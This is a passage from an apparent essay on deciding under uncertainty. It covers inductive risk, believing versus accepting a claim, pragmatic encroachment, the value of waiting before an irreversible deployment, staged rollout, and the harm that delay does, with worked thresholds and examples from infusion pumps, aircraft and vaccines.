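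A stronger objection is that people make choices of this kind long before anyone calculates a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas calls the chance of error "inductive risk", a term she takes from Carl Hempel, and finds it at every stage of research. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides again in 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven of them took a vote because they could not agree on all the slides.

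A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who classes them all as cancer. Wrongly classing growths as harmless could expose the public to more dioxin, while wrongly classing them as cancer could make industry pay for needless controls. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, since they could recognise the higher doses from other damage to the liver. Readers of the study's conclusions might also miss that it used only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a dose that caused cancer in one extra rat per 100. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of even 200 rats cost about $3 million.

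A pump's reviewers face similar choices, such as whether to attribute an odd reading in a trial log to an overdose or a faulty meter. If they settle every doubtful reading in the maker's favour and then report a 1 per cent chance of danger, the hospital can't undo those decisions by choosing a cautious threshold.

*Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* defends Jeffrey by arguing that people can include uncertainty about a probability in the probability itself. If experts think the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 1,000, they can report the average, about one in 2,000, and add how much they expect new data to change it. Ord and colleagues' formula works in the same way. Pathologists could similarly report a 40 per cent chance that a growth is cancer. This would be an improvement, but nobody could do it for every small decision in a large study. Steele argues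 in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that, for similar practical reasons, scientists who advise policy makers have to make value judgements.

According to *Rebuttal to Douglas and Elliott*, Douglas holds that values help to determine how much evidence people need but are not themselves evidence. The usefulness of a claim therefore gives reviewers no reason to believe it. For example, an urgent need for pumps gives a hospital a reason to accept a higher risk, but no reason to think that the risk is lower.

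### Acting on a claim without believing it

Many actions are all-or-nothing, even though belief comes in degrees. A skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break must still either step onto it or stay off, and Jeffrey points out that nobody can arrange to fall in only part of the way. Some philosophers have therefore distinguished believing a claim from accepting it.

Cohen and Bratman use "acceptance" for something a person does, not for the verdict of a discussion. Cohen regards belief as involuntary and a matter of degree, and acceptance as voluntary and all-or-nothing. In a definition quoted in *The rational dimension of understanding*, he describes accepting a claim as a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, likewise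 holds that it can be reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another.

People can believe a claim without accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Bratman's example of someone who believes that a ladder is stable but doesn't accept this until they have checked, because so much depends on it. People can also accept a claim they don't believe. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks that scientists often accept a theory as a good enough basis for research without believing that it is literally true. Similarly, an engineer planning a pump's maintenance might accept that its battery lasts exactly seven days, while knowing that the real figure varies.

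Accepting a claim this way saves effort, but it can be dangerous when the stakes are high. Someone who takes "the system is safe" as a premise treats *q* as zero, so deployment always looks worth *G*. If *q* is really one in 1,000 and *L* is a million times *G*, the expected result is a loss of about 999 times *G*. People should therefore compare *q* with the threshold before they accept the premise, and again before they use it for another purpose. Otherwise, a maker who has accepted that a pump is safe for adults may use the same premise when discussing children without noticing.

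Philosophers also disagree about whether high stakes affect what people may believe, or only what they may do. *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (Quanbeck and Worsnip, 2025) discusses a well-known pair of cases in which a stranger tells you that a train from Boston stops at Foxboro. If you are on holiday and hardly care, you seem justified in believing it. If your career depends on getting to Foxboro quickly, many people think that you are not justified until you have checked, although your evidence is the same. "Pragmatic encroachment" is the view that higher stakes raise the amount of evidence needed for justified belief.

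Critics ask why, in that case, a bribe or a threat shouldn't also affect what is justified. *Acting Upon Uncertain Beliefs* argues that high stakes can make it irrational to use a belief as a premise in reasoning, but that this doesn't show that the belief is unjustified. *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* also holds that moral and practical reasons bear on acceptance. *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* explores the idea that you may know something and still have a stronger reason not to act on it. Quanbeck and Worsnip take a middle position, on which practical considerations can settle whether a person ought to believe a claim or suspend judgement, but only when the evidence permits both, as it sometimes does.

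All of them could agree that a hospital should not use a pump whose risk is above its threshold. The disagreement matters more for what reviewers write than for what the hospital does. If stakes affected justified belief, two panels with identical evidence could be right to report different conclusions because one had children in mind and the other adults. A reader would then have to work out how much of the difference came from the evidence. It seems better for reviewers to report how strong the evidence is and, separately, what they think it is strong enough for.

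### Waiting, learning and irreversible loss

The threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*) applies to a choice between deploying a system now and never deploying it, but people can usually also wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wild land when nobody could undo the development. They showed that if people may later learn more about the costs and benefits, they should be less willing to develop the land now than a simple comparison of expected values would suggest. Leaving the land alone keeps both options open, which is valuable even to people who don't mind risk.

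The same reasoning applies to a system that might fail irreversibly. Suppose that *G* is 100, *L* is 10,000 and the chance of danger is 0.5 per cent. This is below the threshold of about 1 per cent, so deploying the system is better than abandoning it. But in a year engineers will have a test that catches 80 per cent of unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one, and waiting for it would reduce the gain by a tenth. The table gives the expected values, and those for a failure that people could quickly stop and repair, limiting the loss to 100.

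| | Irreversible failure (*L* = 10,000) | Repairable failure (*L* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 49.5 | 99.0 |
| Wait a year and deploy if the system passes the test | 79.6 | 89.5 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing and deploy | 39.6 | 89.1 |

When people can repair the failure, they do best to go ahead and fix any problem that appears. Waiting is better if the failure would be permanent, but only because they will learn something in the meantime. A year of waiting without testing just loses part of the gain from going ahead.

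If waiting costs a share *c* of the gain, and the new test has a detection rate *d*, deploying now is better than waiting only if

*q* < *cG* / (*cG* + *dL*)

This is the original threshold with *G* replaced by the benefit lost by delaying and *L* by the part of the loss that the test would prevent. The new threshold assumes the system would still be worth deploying after passing the test. In the example, the threshold falls from about 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. If *L* is a million times *G*, it falls from one in a million to about one in eight million.

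Regulators often learn by letting people use a system on a small scale, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe for new aircraft. This fits Clifford's view that people sometimes have a duty to act on probabilities that don't yet justify belief, because acting gives them evidence that may justify it later.

However, people who learn in this way have to take the risk first. Suppose that a new type of aircraft has a 5 per cent chance of containing a critical fault, and that the fault would give it an even chance of crashing in every 1,000 hours of flight. After 10,000 hours without a crash, the chance that the fault exists is only about one in 19,500. The regulator would be right to be confident by then, but before the first flight, the chance of a crash during those 10,000 hours was almost 5 per cent.

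This can be acceptable in aviation, because the regulator can ground the fleet after a crash. If the first failure would destroy everything, *L* is at its full size from the first day. The system must then meet the full one-in-a-million standard before anyone switches it on, and a period of safe use can't help it do so.

Staged use works if the early stages limit the loss. A hospital could try a new pump on 20 patients while nurses measure their blood sugar every hour and keep glucose ready, so that an overdose would be treatable. When *L* is small, the threshold is high enough that an ordinary review can meet it, and the trial supplies evidence for the next stage. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents when the same theory predicts how often those should happen.

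Expanding in stages works only if a dangerous flaw appears while the damage is still small. A trial in July would not reveal that the pump repeats a dose when the clocks go back, and the planners at Bikini took false comfort from a smaller explosion two years earlier. Before moving to a larger stage, people should therefore ask what could go wrong there that could not have gone wrong in earlier stages.

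### The harm that delay does

People can be too cautious. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone following this rule would never deploy a system that might cause a catastrophe, however small the probability, if the worst result of not deploying it was milder. Jeffrey objected that people who always follow the rule act as if nature were out to get them. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise but said that nobody had explained when. The risk of an irreversible catastrophe is an obvious candidate for such caution, but only if the cautious option is safe.

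Refusing to act on an accepted claim is often no safer than acting on it. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine has a 1 per cent chance of being contaminated, in which case it would infect every child who received it, and an outbreak is going to infect 2 per cent of unvaccinated children. A doctor who withheld the vaccine for fear of contamination would double each child's danger. Infections from the outbreak would be as real as infections from a bad vaccine, although people might be less likely to blame the doctor for them.

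Delay can also have catastrophic risks of its own. Let *r* be the probability of a loss as large as *L* if people don't deploy the system, and suppose that a safe system would remove this risk. Deployment is then better than doing without the system if

*q* < (*G* + *rL*) / (*G* + *L*)

If *r* is zero, this is the original threshold. If *L* is a million times *G* and *r* is one in 1,000, the threshold rises from one in a million to about one in 1,000. As *L* grows further, the threshold approaches *r*. So when either choice could lead to catastrophe, an enormous *L* is not in itself a reason to wait. The decision depends mainly on which choice makes catastrophe less likely.

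Large gains can also justify acting when success is unlikely. Jeffrey finds this argument in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends the search for knowledge against the suspicion that it is hopeless. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, people should look even if their chance of success is only about one in 1,000. However, Socrates risked only wasted effort and could stop whenever he liked.

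The case against delay is therefore sound in principle, but it depends on *r*, which people who want to deploy a system have a motive to exaggerate. They should count only the danger that this system would remove and that nobody could remove more safely by other means. They should also allow for mistakes in their own argument, as the makers must when they argue that the system is safe. They might calculate, for example, that deployment would avert a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If their argument has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and deployment would avert nothing if it is wrong, then *r* is one in 100,000. The threshold would be about 11 in a million, and a system with a one in 1,000 chance of being unsafe would be roughly 90 times too dangerous to deploy.
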